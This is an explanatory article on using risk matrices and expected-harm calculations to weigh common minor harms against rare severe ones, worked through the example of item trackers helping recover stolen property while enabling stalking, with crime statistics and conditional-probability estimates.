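# Risk matrices for weighing rare severe harms against common minor ones: stalking, theft and surveillance

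## What a risk matrix is, and why trackers set stalking against theft

A risk matrix is a table for ranking harms by how often they happen and how bad they are. Its rows usually stand for frequency and its columns for severity, and each cell holds a priority such as low, medium or high. Engineers, airlines, employers and governments use matrices to decide which dangers to deal with first, often when they have little data.

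A risk matrix is also tempting in a public argument where one side points to a common, minor harm and the other to a rare, severe one. One example is the argument over item trackers, small tags such as Apple's AirTag that report their location to their owners through other people's phones. They help people recover stolen property, but also help stalkers follow their victims.

### Reading the table

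The matrix below comes from the US defence department's system safety standard, as Rodriguez (2012) presented it to an engineering conference in *MIL-STD-882E*. Its rows run from the rarest harms at the top to the most frequent at the bottom, the reverse of the standard's order. It omits the standard's row for hazards that designers have eliminated.

| Frequency | Catastrophic (1) | Critical (2) | Marginal (3) | Negligible (4) |
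|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improbable (E) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Remote (D) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Occasional (C) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Probable (B) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Frequent (A) | High | High | Serious | Medium |

"Catastrophic" covers death, permanent total disability or a loss above $10 million. "Critical" covers permanent partial disability and losses above $1 million. "Marginal" covers an injury that makes someone miss at least a day's work, and "negligible" covers anything smaller, including losses under $100,000. The rows are defined only in words. Across a whole fleet of equipment, a "frequent" harm is experienced continuously, while a "remote" one is unlikely but can reasonably be expected to occur.

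Many organisations also colour the cells. The usual scheme is red for high, amber for medium and green for low (Gregorian and Yoo, 2021, *A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis*). In the defence department, the rating also determines who has to sign. A programme manager can accept a Medium or Low risk, but someone more senior must accept a Serious or High one.

Thieves steal bicycles all the time, and a bicycle costs far less than $100,000, so bicycle theft across a country belongs in row A, column 4, which is rated Medium. A killing by a stalker belongs in column 1. Such killings are rated Serious, above bicycle theft, if the assessor calls them "remote", but Medium, the same as bicycle theft, if the assessor calls them "improbable". The ranking therefore depends on which of two phrases the assessor chooses, "can reasonably be expected to occur" or "unlikely to occur, but possible",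 and no number separates them.

Putting crime on this table also stretches the standard somewhat, because it defines a mishap as an event that causes unintentional harm. Thieves and stalkers act on purpose and, unlike a leaking fuel tank, may change their methods when a safeguard gets in their way.

### Where the matrix came from

*A Brief History of Risk Assessments* (Pells, 2025) traces the idea behind the risk matrix back to 1662, when Antoine Arnauld and Pierre Nicole published their *Logic*. They complained that people consider only the size of the harm they fear and ignore how likely it is, and argued that fear should be in proportion to both.

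The origin of the risk matrix is disputed. Gregorian and Yoo report one claim for Napoleon and another for David Hussey, a business author who described a "risk matrix" in 1978. The American military record is easier to follow, and McAllister and Turner trace it edition by edition in *Evolution of MIL-STD-882E*. The first MIL-STD-882, in 1969, had hazard levels but no matrix. The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882A* (1977) covered hazard severity and probability under separate headings, with no table combining them. The matrix first appeared in an appendix to the 1984 edition, 882B.

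The 1993 edition, 882C, added example numbers. "Frequent" meant a probability above one in ten, and "remote" meant anything between one in a thousand and one in a million. According to McAllister and Turner, a committee chose these numbers. The table had too few rows to go down by a factor of ten each time, so the committee skipped from a thousandth to a millionth, a figure from munitions work that had seemed out of reach. 882C also didn't specify whether the numbers applied to one item or a whole fleet, which can change the answer enormously. The current edition, 882E, uses words again in its main text and keeps example numbers in an appendix.

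Moseman (2024), in *Retrospective on the risk matrix, part 1*, searched the historical literature for the matrix's foundations and found no testing or mathematics. Moseman concludes that the format came into engineering from questionnaires that ask people to rate their preferences on a short scale. Still, defence managers told Gregorian and Yoo that the matrix gets senior people to the worst risks quickly, and a shared picture can improve a discussion even when the ratings are rough. But the matrix's popularity is poor evidence that its ratings are right, and Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, counts 24 separate problems with such matrices.

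Risk matrices are popular. The Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a set of local safety rules, still ties its own "high risk" level to the one in 882E. In workplace safety, a three-by-three version became common. In aviation, the usual form is five by five, according to ICAO's *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2023), a guide from the United Nations' civil aviation agency. The guide sorts the 25 cells into intolerable, tolerable and acceptable. If a risk is rated intolerable, the airline must reduce it at once or stop the activity.

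ICAO also advises checking that the remedy for one danger does not create another, which matters a good deal for trackers. In its example, airlines reinforced cockpit doors after the attacks of September 2001 to keep hijackers out, and in 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used one to lock the captain out and flew the aircraft into a mountainside.

Governments use the same grid for whole countries. The UK Government published its grid in the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) in July. Its accompanying *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) divides likelihood into percentage bands, from under 0.2% to over 25%. A future pandemic has a catastrophic impact and a likelihood of 5–25%. A national power outage is also catastrophic, but its likelihood is low.

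Unlike the military standard, the register includes deliberate harms such as terrorism and cyber attacks. Officials judge the likelihood of these over two years and of natural or accidental harms over five, reasoning that malicious threats change faster. This is sensible, but it means two risks can share a likelihood band when one is two and a half times as likely as the other in any given year. At a steady rate, a 5% chance over two years is about 2.5% a year, and a 5% chance over five years is about 1% a year.

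### Frequency, severity and expected harm

**Frequency** is how often a harm happens in a stated population over a stated period, such as the number of bicycle thefts per year in London. "Probability" is the better word for a single case, such as the chance that somebody steals a particular bicycle this year. **Severity** is how bad one occurrence is for those who suffer it.

**Expected harm** is frequency multiplied by severity. Suppose a restaurant's kitchen staff suffer 40 small burns a year, losing half a day's work to each. Once every five years, someone falls down the cellar stairs and misses 60 days of work.

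- Burns: 40 per year × 0.5 days = 20 days lost per year.
- Falls: 0.2 per year × 60 days = 12 days lost per year.

One fall is 120 times as bad as one burn, but burns happen 200 times as often, so burns do more expected harm. Falls would do more if a typical fall meant losing more than 100 days.

The multiplication works because days form a ratio scale, which has a true zero, so 60 days is twice as many as 30. The column numbers in the military table form an ordinal scale. They show the order of the categories but not the distance between them, so arithmetic on them has no clear meaning. An assessor could also reasonably rate both burns and falls Medium, which would hide the difference that the calculation showed.

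### How a tracker finds a bicycle, or a person

Apple launched the AirTag in April 2021, and the second generation sold for $29 in early 2026. Smith describes how it works in *Are Apple's New AirTags More Problematic Than They Are Helpful?* The tag has no satellite receiver, but it sends out a short-range Bluetooth signal. When a stranger's iPhone detects the signal, the phone supplies its own position, which the tag's owner sees in Apple's Find My app. The stranger doesn't have to do anything. Millions of people's iPhones, iPads and Macs make up this network (Mozilla, *Apple AirTag*, 2023), so a tag can report from almost anywhere people go.

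A tag sends the same signal whether it is under a saddle or under a car's carpet. The Guardian's *'I didn't want it anywhere near me'* describes how Laura found a tag the size of a ten-pence piece beneath the carpet in the back of her car. She had recently separated from her partner, who had moved their son's child seat into the car the day before. Gerhardt, Fassl and colleagues, in *AirTag-Facilitated Stalking Protection*, write that the tag is suited to stalking because it is small, cheap and precise, which are also the qualities owners like.

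Apple's main answer to stalking is the unwanted-tracking alert. iPhones and many Android phones warn their users when an unknown AirTag is moving with them, and a tag that has been away from its owner for long enough starts to make a noise. Cult of Mac's *Apple won't make AirTag better at tracking thieves* explains why these alerts also warn thieves. A thief riding off on a tagged bicycle and a woman driving a secretly tagged car produce the same pattern, a tag that is far from its owner and close to somebody else, and the phone can't distinguish between them.

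Theft recovery and stalking prevention conflict over secrecy, since the owner of a stolen bicycle wants the tag to stay unnoticed and so does the stalker. Other changes can help both owners and victims. A louder speaker makes it easier to find lost keys and also a hidden tag, so Cult of Mac's conclusion that AirTags cannot become better at catching thieves without becoming better for stalkers is too broad as a general rule. Even on secrecy, Educated Guesswork, a technical blog, treats it as an open question whether designers could improve privacy without making the tags much less useful. It also points out another conflict, which is that tags change their identifiers so that outsiders cannot easily follow them, but those changes may make it harder for a scanning app to notice that one tag has been following somebody all day.

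### The two complaints

Owners have a real grievance, because trackers can help recover stolen property. One user of MacRumors, a forum for Apple customers, tracked a stolen item worth $2,500, and the police used the location to recover it and arrest the thief. Cult of Mac reports that a Virginia carpenter's AirTags led the police to about 15,000 stolen tools. To such owners, every improvement in the anti-stalking alerts seems to help thieves, and another MacRumors user complained that a tag which thieves can easily locate is "just a useless fashion accessory". A more serious point from the same discussion is that determined stalkers can buy other cheap trackers anyway. If they do, weakening the AirTag makes it less useful to owners and protects fewer people than it seems to.

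The argument for favouring owners assumes that theft is far more common than stalking with a tracker. A reader of Cult of Mac guessed that there is perhaps one person in a bad situation for every 10,000 pieces of lost luggage. That is only a guess, and it concerns lost luggage rather than theft. Even if the ratio were right, it would favour the owners only if one case of stalking were less than 10,000 times as bad as one lost suitcase. The same reader argued that stalkers are easy to trace because each tag belongs to a registered account. Snopes' *Were Apple AirTag Trackers Being Used by Stalkers?* quotes a company statement in which Apple offers to help the police with information about an unknown tag. But the victim has to find the tag first, and she may find it only because of the alert.

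Victims' advocates emphasize severity, because violence against a stalking victim can end in injury or death, and recovering a stolen bicycle doesn't make up for that. Violet Alvarez of the Suzy Lamplugh Trust, a British charity that supports stalking victims, told The Guardian that the AirTag was "quite an issue" because it is so easy to use and so hard to notice. The charity is named after an estate agent who disappeared in 1986 and who police presume was murdered. The National Cybersecurity Alliance's *Apple AirTags* describes monitoring someone's location as a possible first stage of stalking, which is a reason to interrupt it early.

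This argument has the reverse of the gap in the owners' argument. Stalking can end in death, but that doesn't establish how often it does, or how often a death would not have happened without a tracker. The available counts are also hard to interpret. *AirTags Are Used for Stalking Far More than Previously Reported* (Schneier, 2022) drew attention to police records, and readers disagreed about what the cases meant. Some suggested that a victim receiving an alert showed the safeguard working. Others replied that the records could include only people who had received a warning, and that a warning does not stop a stalker.

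Theft and stalking also vary in severity. A minor theft can lead to severe harm, partly because of the tracker. Stephen Herbert used a tag to find his stolen scooter, went to get it himself, and was badly beaten by the thieves, who kept the scooter. Some stalking victims find the tag within hours and come to no physical harm, though they may be frightened for a long time afterwards.

### The steps, in order

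Krisper divides a matrix assessment into five phases: choose the factors, rate them, combine the ratings, rank the results and decide. *MIL-STD-882E* (Gill, 2012) sets out the military process in eight elements and adds a check that the chosen measure has reduced the risk. Trackers need a somewhat longer sequence, because stalking and theft harm different people and a single safeguard affects both risks.

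1. Decide what counts as one theft and one case of stalking, and find out how often each happens in the same population over the same period.
2. Estimate how often stalking leads to violence, and how often it leads to death.
3. Rate how severe each harm is, on a ratio scale if one is available.
4. Combine frequency with severity, and watch for the errors that a matrix introduces at this point.
5. Work the comparison in numbers, including the break-even ratio, which is the number of thefts whose total expected harm equals that of one severe case of stalking.
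6. Decide whether severe harms deserve more weight than the multiplication gives them.
7. Choose a safeguard by its marginal effect, meaning the thefts and the stalking that it would add or prevent, whatever the total size of either problem.
8. Compare the answer with the way courts, police forces and shops already weigh the same harms.

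## Deciding what counts as one harm and how often it happens

Each row of the comparison needs to specify an event, a population and a period. The claim "stalking is rare" specifies none of these, so two people can argue about it while counting different things.

It is easy to compare rates that cover different periods by mistake. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2024) reported that 20.2% of women in England and Wales had experienced stalking since the age of 16, but only 4% had in the year to March 2024. For men the figures were 8.7% and 2.3%. Theft figures are usually annual, so comparing them with the 20.2% makes stalking of women look about five times as common as the annual figure would.

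A theft happens on a particular day, but stalking is a pattern of conduct that may include hundreds of messages and go on for months, so statisticians usually count the people who experienced it in a year. Women's Aid, a British domestic abuse charity, objects that such counts leave out how many times each person suffered. Counting victims instead of incidents changes the theft figures too. *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS* (Bureau of Justice Statistics, 2025), which summarises the main American crime survey, puts property crimes against households at 13.1 million. The Bureau also found that 7.34% of households, about 9.8 million, had experienced at least one.

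A workable choice for trackers is to count all the stalking of one person in a year as one harm, and each theft as one harm. The severity figure for stalking then has to cover the whole year, including the victim's fear, and not just the day they found the tag.

The population matters because American statisticians give theft rates per household and stalking rates per person. There are 97.6 property crimes per 1,000 households and about 13 stalking victims per 1,000 people, so property crime looks more than seven times as common as stalking. But the total number of property crimes is less than four times the total number of stalking victims, because most households contain more than one person.

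### How the definition changes the category

In 2019, the Bureau of Justice Statistics ran a stalking survey that asked people aged 16 or older about 12 kinds of unwanted behaviour over the previous 12 months (Office on Violence Against Women, 2022). To count as a victim, a person had to experience the same behaviour more than once, or at least two different behaviours. The conduct also had to cause fear or substantial distress, or be enough to frighten a reasonable person.

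The last column below uses the example numbers from the 1993 military standard, taken here as one person's chance of the harm in a year. "Probable" runs from one in ten down to one in a hundred, "occasional" down to one in a thousand, and "remote" down to one in a million.

| What counts as the harm | People in a year | Share of residents aged 16+ | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any stalking | 3,419,710 | 1.3% | Probable |
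| Stalking that used any technology | 2,738,470 | 1.1% | Probable |
| Stalking that included tracking by a device or app | 394,000 | 0.15% | Occasional |
| The same, but with no unwanted calls or texts | 168,150 | 0.06% | Remote |

The bottom row comes from the bureau's narrower category of "cyberstalking", which leaves out everyone who also received unwanted calls, voicemails or texts. A woman whose ex-husband tracks her car and texts her all night is therefore not counted, although her case sounds worse than one with tracking alone.

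A survey of living people can't count deaths from stalking, but the murder rate sets an upper limit, since killings by stalkers are only some of all killings. The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) gives a rate of 5.0 murders per 100,000 people for 2019, or 0.005%. Stalking that ends in death is therefore "remote" at most, and it would drop to "improbable" if fewer than one murder in 50 followed stalking, a share that has to be estimated separately.

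So two opposing speakers can use the same survey and honestly call stalking "probable" in one case and stalking with a tracker "occasional" or "remote" in the other. The categories also depend on whether the rows describe one person or a whole country, a choice the 1993 standard left open. For the United States as a whole, 394,000 cases a year is more than a thousand a day, which is "frequent" by any ordinary reading.

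### Narrowing theft in the same way

Theft needs the same treatment. In October 2026, the ONS estimated that people and households in England and Wales suffered 2.7 million thefts in the year to June. That total includes burglaries and thefts of cars, bicycles, bags and items outside people's homes. Official statistics don't show how many of the stolen items carried a tag, so the next two figures are invented. Suppose 5% of the thefts involved a tagged item, and the tag led to its recovery in one in five of those cases.

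- All thefts: 2.7 million, or 5.5 for every 100 people aged 16 or older (probable).
- Thefts of tagged items: 135,000, or 0.28 per 100 (occasional).
- Thefts in which the tag leads to recovery: 27,000, or 0.055 per 100 (remote).

Both assumptions could be several times too high or too low. Even the 27,000 would overstate what the tags achieved if the police would have found some of the property anyway, though they probably wouldn't have found much. The FBI reports that American police cleared 17.4% of property crimes in 2025, mostly by arresting someone, and an arrest doesn't mean the owner got anything back.

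The theft count also leaves out some stolen items that people like to tag with trackers, such as a company's tools or a visitor's suitcase, because the survey excludes businesses and tourists. Trackers also help people find lost luggage, but that benefit belongs in a separate row.

Much of the public argument compares a broad definition of one harm with a narrow definition of the other. An owner might compare all 2.7 million thefts with stalking that ends in death. Even if stalkers had committed all 512 homicides that police in England and Wales recorded that year, theft would be about 5,300 times as common. A victims' advocate might instead compare all 1.9 million people who experienced stalking with the 27,000 recoveries, and find stalking 70 times as common. Neither comparison helps much with a decision about trackers. It would be better to compare stalking that uses a tag with thefts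 of tagged items, and better still to compare the stalking that tags make possible with the recoveries they make possible.

### The latest official figures

| | England and Wales | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Theft, survey | 2.7 million incidents, year to June 2026 | 13.1 million household property crimes, 2024 |
| Theft, police | 1.6 million offences, year to June 2026 | 5.2 million property crimes, 2025 |
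| Stalking, survey | 1.9 million people (3.9%), year to March 2026 | 3.4 million people (1.3%), 2019 |
| Stalking, police | 142,918 offences, year to June 2026 | Not in the FBI's headline estimates |

The American survey figure for theft comes from the latest full results. Preliminary estimates for 2025 came out on 26 October 2026, according to the Office of Justice Programs' *News Releases*.

In England and Wales, interviewers visit people aged 16 or older at home and ask about the previous 12 months. Because the interviews are spread over a year, the latest theft estimate covers events from July 2024 to May 2026. Respondents complete the stalking questions themselves, in private. ONS publishes the stalking results separately, and its headline total of 9.7 million crimes includes theft but not stalking.

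The stalking estimate is less settled than the theft estimate. It was 2.9%, or 1.4 million people, in the ONS survey for the year to March 2025, and 3.9% a year later. In July 2026 ONS delayed the newer figure for further quality checks, and it published the figure in October. ONS says changes to the questionnaire probably affected the domestic abuse figures, which come from the same private section as the stalking figures. Stalking may therefore not have risen by a third in a year, and an assessor would do better to run the comparison with both percentages.

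American estimates vary even more. The Bureau of Justice Statistics counted 3.8 million stalking victims in 2016, while a survey by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) at roughly the same time found about 13.4 million over 12 months. VAWnet's *National Intimate Partner and Sexual Violence Survey*, a summary in an online library on domestic violence, gives the CDC figures as 6.9% of women and 4.1% of men. Differences in the questions and in the threshold for stalking probably explain most of the gap.

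The CDC's lifetime figures have a similar problem. In 2016/17, 31.2% of women said they had been stalked at some point in their lives. By 2023/24, the share was 22.5%, according to VAWnet's *National Intimate Partner and Sexual Violence Survey* (2025). Most of the adult women alive in 2016 were still alive seven years later, and those who had already been stalked would still count in the lifetime figure. A drop that large must therefore come mostly from how the survey measured stalking or whom it reached, even if stalking had become much less common.

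### Why surveys and police records disagree

British survey and police figures look fairly close for crime as a whole. The Ministry of Justice's *Crime statistics* (2026) lists 9.7 million incidents in the survey and 7.1 million offences in police records. The gap is much wider for stalking, with about 13 victims in the survey for every offence the police recorded.

Police records miss many stalking cases, mainly because most victims don't go to the police. In the 2019 American survey, 29% of stalking victims had done so. Among those who had not, who could give more than one reason, about 42% thought the matter wasn't important enough, 33% thought the police couldn't do anything, and 8% feared the offender. Victims whose stalkers used only technology were less likely to go to the police (23%) than those who also experienced traditional stalking, such as someone waiting outside their house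 (32%). Police records may therefore miss electronic stalking more often than traditional stalking.

Theft victims also often don't report the crime to the police, but reporting depends on what they lost. Americans reported 75% of vehicle thefts in 2024 and only 25% of other thefts, excluding burglary. Most of the things people attach a tracking tag to are in the second group, so police figures overstate car theft's share of all thefts.

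Police records also include victims that household surveys leave out. Shoplifting accounts for 519,516 of the 1.6 million thefts recorded by police in England and Wales, nearly a third, and the household survey contains none of it. For the United States, *The Nation's Two Crime Measures, 2015–2024* (Remrey and Tinney, 2026) gives a survey rate of 29.8 property crimes reported to the police per 1,000 households in 2024, or about 4 million crimes. The police counted about 6 million, including crimes against businesses, homeless people and people in institutions, which the survey doesn't cover. As a measure of household theft, the police count therefore omits unreported thefts and includes crimes that aren't household thefts.

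Recording rules can change a count without any change in behaviour. Police in England and Wales recorded 2,885 stalking offences in the year to March 2015 and 129,076 in the year to March 2024, a 45-fold rise, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *Experiences of stalking*. ONS attributes this rise partly to counting rules and to victims' greater willingness to come forward. An assessor who relied on police records would have moved stalking from "remote" to "occasional" over those years, even though the survey estimate stayed roughly flat.

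In police records for England and Wales, theft is about 11 times as common as stalking, but the survey finds only about 1.4 thefts for every stalking victim. The survey is the better source for both harms, and ONS recommends it. The best British figures therefore give little support to the owners' assumption that theft is far more common than stalking, unless the comparison is limited to stalking with trackers.

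### How much stalking involves a tracker

The best-known figure comes from Apple, which reportedly received more than 40,000 stalking reports between April 2021 and April 2024, according to MacRumors' *Apple Faces Dozens of Lawsuits Over AirTag Stalking After Class Action Denied*. That is about 13,000 a year, a thirtieth of the number of Americans who told interviewers in 2019 that a stalker had tracked them with a device or app.

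The 40,000 figure counts reports to Apple, which may differ from the number of victims. One victim could complain twice, and most victims of tracking may never contact the company. To turn the total into a rate, an assessor would need to know how many tags were in use, or how many people had phones that could warn them about one. The total also doesn't show how many reports followed a false alarm, such as one set off by a relative's keys in a borrowed car.

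Two sets of invented assumptions show how much this matters. If half the reports were genuine and one victim in ten contacted Apple, there were 200,000 victims over the three years. If one report in ten was genuine and half of all victims contacted Apple, there were 8,000. The trend is also hard to interpret. The lawsuits say that Apple's alerts originally took much longer to arrive, and faster alerts could produce more reports from the same amount of stalking.

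The other prominent figure is that 44% of stalking victims have experienced location tracking. It comes from an online survey of 5,253 people in *Please Unstalk Me* (Heinrich, Würsching and Hollick, 2024). About 19% of all respondents had experienced stalking and 8.5% had experienced location tracking, and the 44% is the second number divided by the first. It doesn't measure how much of the public has been tracked or what share of trackers stalkers use.

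The figure is not limited to the past year or to tracking by AirTag. Heinrich and colleagues also counted a single occasion of unwanted tracking as stalking, whereas the official American survey requires repeated conduct. Their broader definition raises the percentage, because someone who was tracked once and experienced no other stalking counts as both a stalking victim and a tracked one. Of the roughly 1,005 stalking victims in their survey, 445 had been tracked. If 100 of those 445 were single occasions with no other stalking, removing them would leave 345 out of 905, or 38%.

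An online survey may also attract people with a particular interest in the subject, and respondents can be wrong about whether anyone was tracking them. Both problems could inflate the 44%, while undiscovered tags would lower it because nobody can report them. The net effect is unclear, though I expect the broad definition to matter more than the missed tags.

The same researchers run AirGuard, a phone app that warns people about unknown trackers, and their data show how common false alarms can be. By default, AirGuard sends a warning after detecting the same tag in three different places over at least an hour. It sends about 1,400 warnings a day. Even spread over all of its roughly 200,000 installations, that is two or three a year for each one, and stalking is very unlikely to be that common among users. Heinrich and colleagues give the example of a flight, where another passenger's tag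 loses contact with its owner's phone and appears to follow everyone on board. Counts of warnings are therefore a poor measure of stalking. The paper also cites three cases in which tracking ended in the victim's death, but these come from news reports, so three is a minimum.

Janickyj (2026) notes that the stalking questions in the Crime Survey for England and Wales cover six behaviours, and the main ONS bulletin gives no separate figure for trackers. The survey's wording also makes it hard to separate electronic stalking from other stalking. One question combines cards and letters with text messages, and *Online and offline stalking victimisation in the Crime Survey*, from the British violence research group VISION, recommends splitting it in two.

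For now, an assessor has to use a share from another source. In the 2019 American survey, 11.5% of all stalking victims reported tracking by a device or app. Applied to the 1.9 million victims in England and Wales, that is about 220,000 people a year, or "occasional". The 44% gives about 840,000, or "probable". The lower figure is the safer starting point because it comes from a nationally representative survey that covered a single year and counted only repeated conduct. But it includes phone apps, so the number of people stalked with an item tracker could be well below 220,000. It also predates the AirTag, so the number could have grown since. Asking a random sample of people whether they had found a tag in the past year, and what kind, would narrow the range considerably, though it would miss tags that nobody finds.

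## Estimating how often stalking turns into violence

The stalking counts include many people whose stalkers never touched them. To judge how severe the harm is, an assessor needs to know how many cases end in injury or death. One way to estimate this is a chain of conditional probabilities, each of which is the share of cases at one stage that reach the next:

P(death | stalking) = P(any violence | stalking) × P(serious violence | any violence) × P(death | serious violence)

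The vertical bar means "given". If 30% of stalkers were violent, 20% of the violent ones did serious harm, and 1% of those killed the victim, the chance of death would be 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.01, or 6 in 10,000. Errors also multiply, so if each of the three figures were double its true value, the answer would be eight times the true value. The stages are ordered by severity, which may differ from the order of events, since a stalker's first assault can be fatal.

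### From stalking to violence

Rosenfeld (2004), in *Violence risk factors in stalking and obsessional harassment*, pooled 13 published studies covering 11 separate samples and 1,155 people, and found violence in 38.7% of cases. Serious violence occurred in about 6% of cases, or roughly one violent case in six or seven. By victims' own reports, 37% were injured, but Rosenfeld notes that this included cuts and bruises, and none of those victims described life-threatening violence.

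*Risk Factors for Violence in Stalking Perpetration* (Churcher and Nesca, 2013) updated that review with 25 data sets covering 5,114 people. Of the 2,995 stalkers, 35.4% had been violent, and of the 2,119 victims, 28.4% had suffered physical harm. Because the paper is an update of the earlier review, the agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it looks.

The rates behind these averages also vary widely. The rate was 9.4% in a sample of 197 American victims and 47.6% in a sample of 42 American stalkers from clinical records. Some of this variation comes from how studies define violence. *Risk Factors for Severe Violence in Intimate Partner Stalking Situations* (Bendlin and Sheridan, 2019) cites a study of 59 stalkers that found a violence rate of 60% because it counted attacks on property. Churcher and Nesca counted only physical or sexual violence and list 15 violent stalkers in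 the same study, or 25%.

### Why clinics and police files may overstate the rate

Most of this research covers stalkers already identified by the police, a court or a clinic, which milder cases are less likely to reach. *Assessing and Managing the Risks in the Stalking Situation* (Mullen et al., 2006) reports that nearly half of stalking episodes last no more than two weeks, and that the stalker in these is typically a stranger. Few of these stalkers are likely to reach a forensic clinic. The paper also reports that 30–40% of victims receive explicit threats, while more than 60% of the stalkers whom courts send for assessment have made them. It reports that 10–33% of victims are assaulted.

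An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose stalkers assault 150 of every 1,000 victims, and 90 of those 150 report the stalking to the police, as do 200 of the other 850. Then 29% of all victims have reported it, the same share as in the 2019 American survey. But 90 of the 290 victims in the police files, or 31%, would have been assaulted, about twice the true rate of 15%.

The type of sample can't fully explain why the rates differ. Churcher and Nesca's list includes 298 Finnish students who had experienced stalking, and 46% of them reported violence, as high a rate as in several police samples. In another group of victims, 432 Australians, 17.4% reported violence. Police and clinical files can also miss assaults that victims don't report. Mullen and colleagues noted in 2006 that nobody had followed a representative group of stalking cases forward in time, which would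 settle the matter. Until someone does, 10% to 39% is a fair range for any violence, and the rate for all stalking is probably in the lower half.

### Why most stalked women are not killed even if most killed women were stalked

*Stalking and Intimate Partner Femicide* (McFarlane, Campbell and colleagues, 1999) provides the best-known evidence on deaths. The researchers used closed police records from ten American cities to find 141 women whose current or former partners had killed them and 65 who had survived an attempt. They interviewed the survivors, and relatives or others who had known the dead women well, about 18 kinds of stalking behaviour in the 12 months before the attack. At least one had occurred before 76% of the killings and 85% of the attempts. The most common was following or spying on the woman, which a hidden tracker makes easier. It preceded 53% of the killings.

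Other studies give very different percentages. An earlier study in North Carolina found stalking before only 23.4% of partner killings. McFarlane and colleagues think this figure was lower than theirs mainly because the study relied on what the police knew, whereas relatives knew more. *Tracking Stalking for High Harm Outcomes* (Ralph, 2022) cites a review of 358 killings of women that found stalking behaviours in 94%.

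People often turn such figures around and conclude that a stalked woman is likely to be murdered. But 76% is the probability of stalking given a killing, and an assessor needs the probability of a killing given stalking. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

P(killed | stalked) = P(stalked | killed) × P(killed) ÷ P(stalked)

McFarlane and colleagues quote most of the other figures the calculation needs, for the United States in the mid-1990s. It also needs the number of adult women, which was roughly 100 million.

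- **P(stalked):** 1% of women experienced stalking in a year, and a current or former partner was responsible in 62% of cases. That gives 0.62%, or 620,000 women.
- **P(killed):** partners committed nearly 2,000 murders in 1996, and almost three in four of the victims were women. That gives about 1,500 women, or 0.0015%.
- **P(stalked | killed):** 76%.

The answer is 0.76 × 0.000015 ÷ 0.0062, or about 0.0018. In a year, roughly one in 540 women stalked by a partner was killed by him. Replacing the 76% with North Carolina's 23.4% gives about one in 1,800. Even if partners had stalked every woman they killed, the figure would be only about one in 410, because far more women were stalked than murdered.

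The figure of one in 540 is probably too high, because the two definitions of stalking don't match. The national survey required repeated conduct that would frighten a reasonable person, while McFarlane and colleagues counted a single "yes" on the list of 18 behaviours as stalking, and that list included threatening to leave the victim.

The same numbers also show why victims' advocates take stalking so seriously. If 1,140 of the 1,500 murdered women had been stalked, the other 360 came from the more than 99 million women who had not been, a risk of about one in 276,000. The risk for stalked women was about 500 times as high, or about 50 times as high using the North Carolina percentage. The mismatch in definitions inflates the first ratio, and neither ratio shows that stalking caused the deaths. In the national survey, 81% of women stalked by a husband or live-in partner had also been assaulted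 by him, and a violent man may both stalk and kill. Even so, one can consistently believe that very few stalked women are killed and that stalking is a serious warning sign.

Comparing the number of deaths a rate implies with total murders is a useful check. Churcher and Nesca cite an estimate that about 2% of stalking cases end in homicide. Applied to the 3.4 million Americans who experienced stalking in 2019, that rate would mean about 68,000 deaths, roughly four times the total number of US murders that year, so the 2% can't apply to everyone who experiences stalking.

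The calculation also helps to place these deaths on the matrix. About 350 to 1,140 killings a year in a country of some 265 million people is 1.3 to 4.3 per million. In the 1993 military numbers, "improbable" means less than one in a million, so stalking that ended in a partner killing was "remote" in the 1990s, though the lower estimate is only just above the cutoff. Adding killings by other stalkers would raise the rate.

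The table combines the stages for 10,000 stalking cases. The lower figure for serious violence assumes that the same share of violent cases is serious as in Rosenfeld's review. The figure for deaths is based on the number of women killed by partners divided by the number of women stalked by anyone.

| Outcome per 10,000 cases | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Any violence | 1,000 | 3,870 |
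| Serious violence | 155 | 600 |
| Death | 4 | 11 |

These rows come from different populations and decades, so they are only rough guides. None is specific to stalking with a tracker. That could be more dangerous than average because it reveals where the victim is, or less dangerous if cheap tags attract people who would not otherwise have stalked anyone.

### What a study with no deaths can show

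At these rates, a study of several hundred stalking cases may well contain no deaths, but that would not mean the risk is zero. Surgeons face the same problem when an operation has always gone well. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended that surgeons use a formula often called the rule of three. If an event has not happened in n cases, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n, provided n is more than 30.

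If the chance of death in each case is p, the chance of seeing no deaths in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The rule's upper limit is the value of p that makes this 5%. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so np is about 3 at the limit. With 1,000 cases, the upper limit is about 3 in 1,000.

A study of 1,000 stalking victims that found no deaths would be consistent even with a death rate of one in 540. If the true rate were one in 1,800, the study would more likely than not find no deaths. Lowering the upper limit to one in 1,800 would require about 5,400 cases without a death.

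The rule works only if a death could have appeared in the data, which rules out surveys of living victims.

The limit is also easy to misuse as an estimate. Three deaths per 1,000 victims would mean about 10,000 deaths a year among the Americans who reported stalking in 2019, and the murder figures don't support that. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such cautious limits can backfire when used in later decision calculations, and recommends using all the available information. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that multiplying several upper limits makes the result even more pessimistic. In a chain like the one above, it is better to use a best estimate at each stage and then test how much the answer changes as those estimates vary.

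### Which stalkers become violent

Churcher and Nesca also measured how strongly various facts about a stalker correlated with violence, on a scale where 0 means no correlation and 1 means a perfect one.

| Factor | Correlation with violence |
|---|---|
| Former intimate partner | 0.36 |
| Threats | 0.32 |
| Criminal history | 0.19 |
| History of violence | 0.19 |
| Substance abuse | 0.18 |
| Male stalker | 0.14 |
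| Personality disorder | 0.12 |
| Psychosis | −0.13 |

None of these is strong enough by itself to identify violent stalkers. The negative figure for psychosis means psychotic stalkers were somewhat less likely to be violent, although Churcher and Nesca caution that the content of a delusion can matter a great deal.

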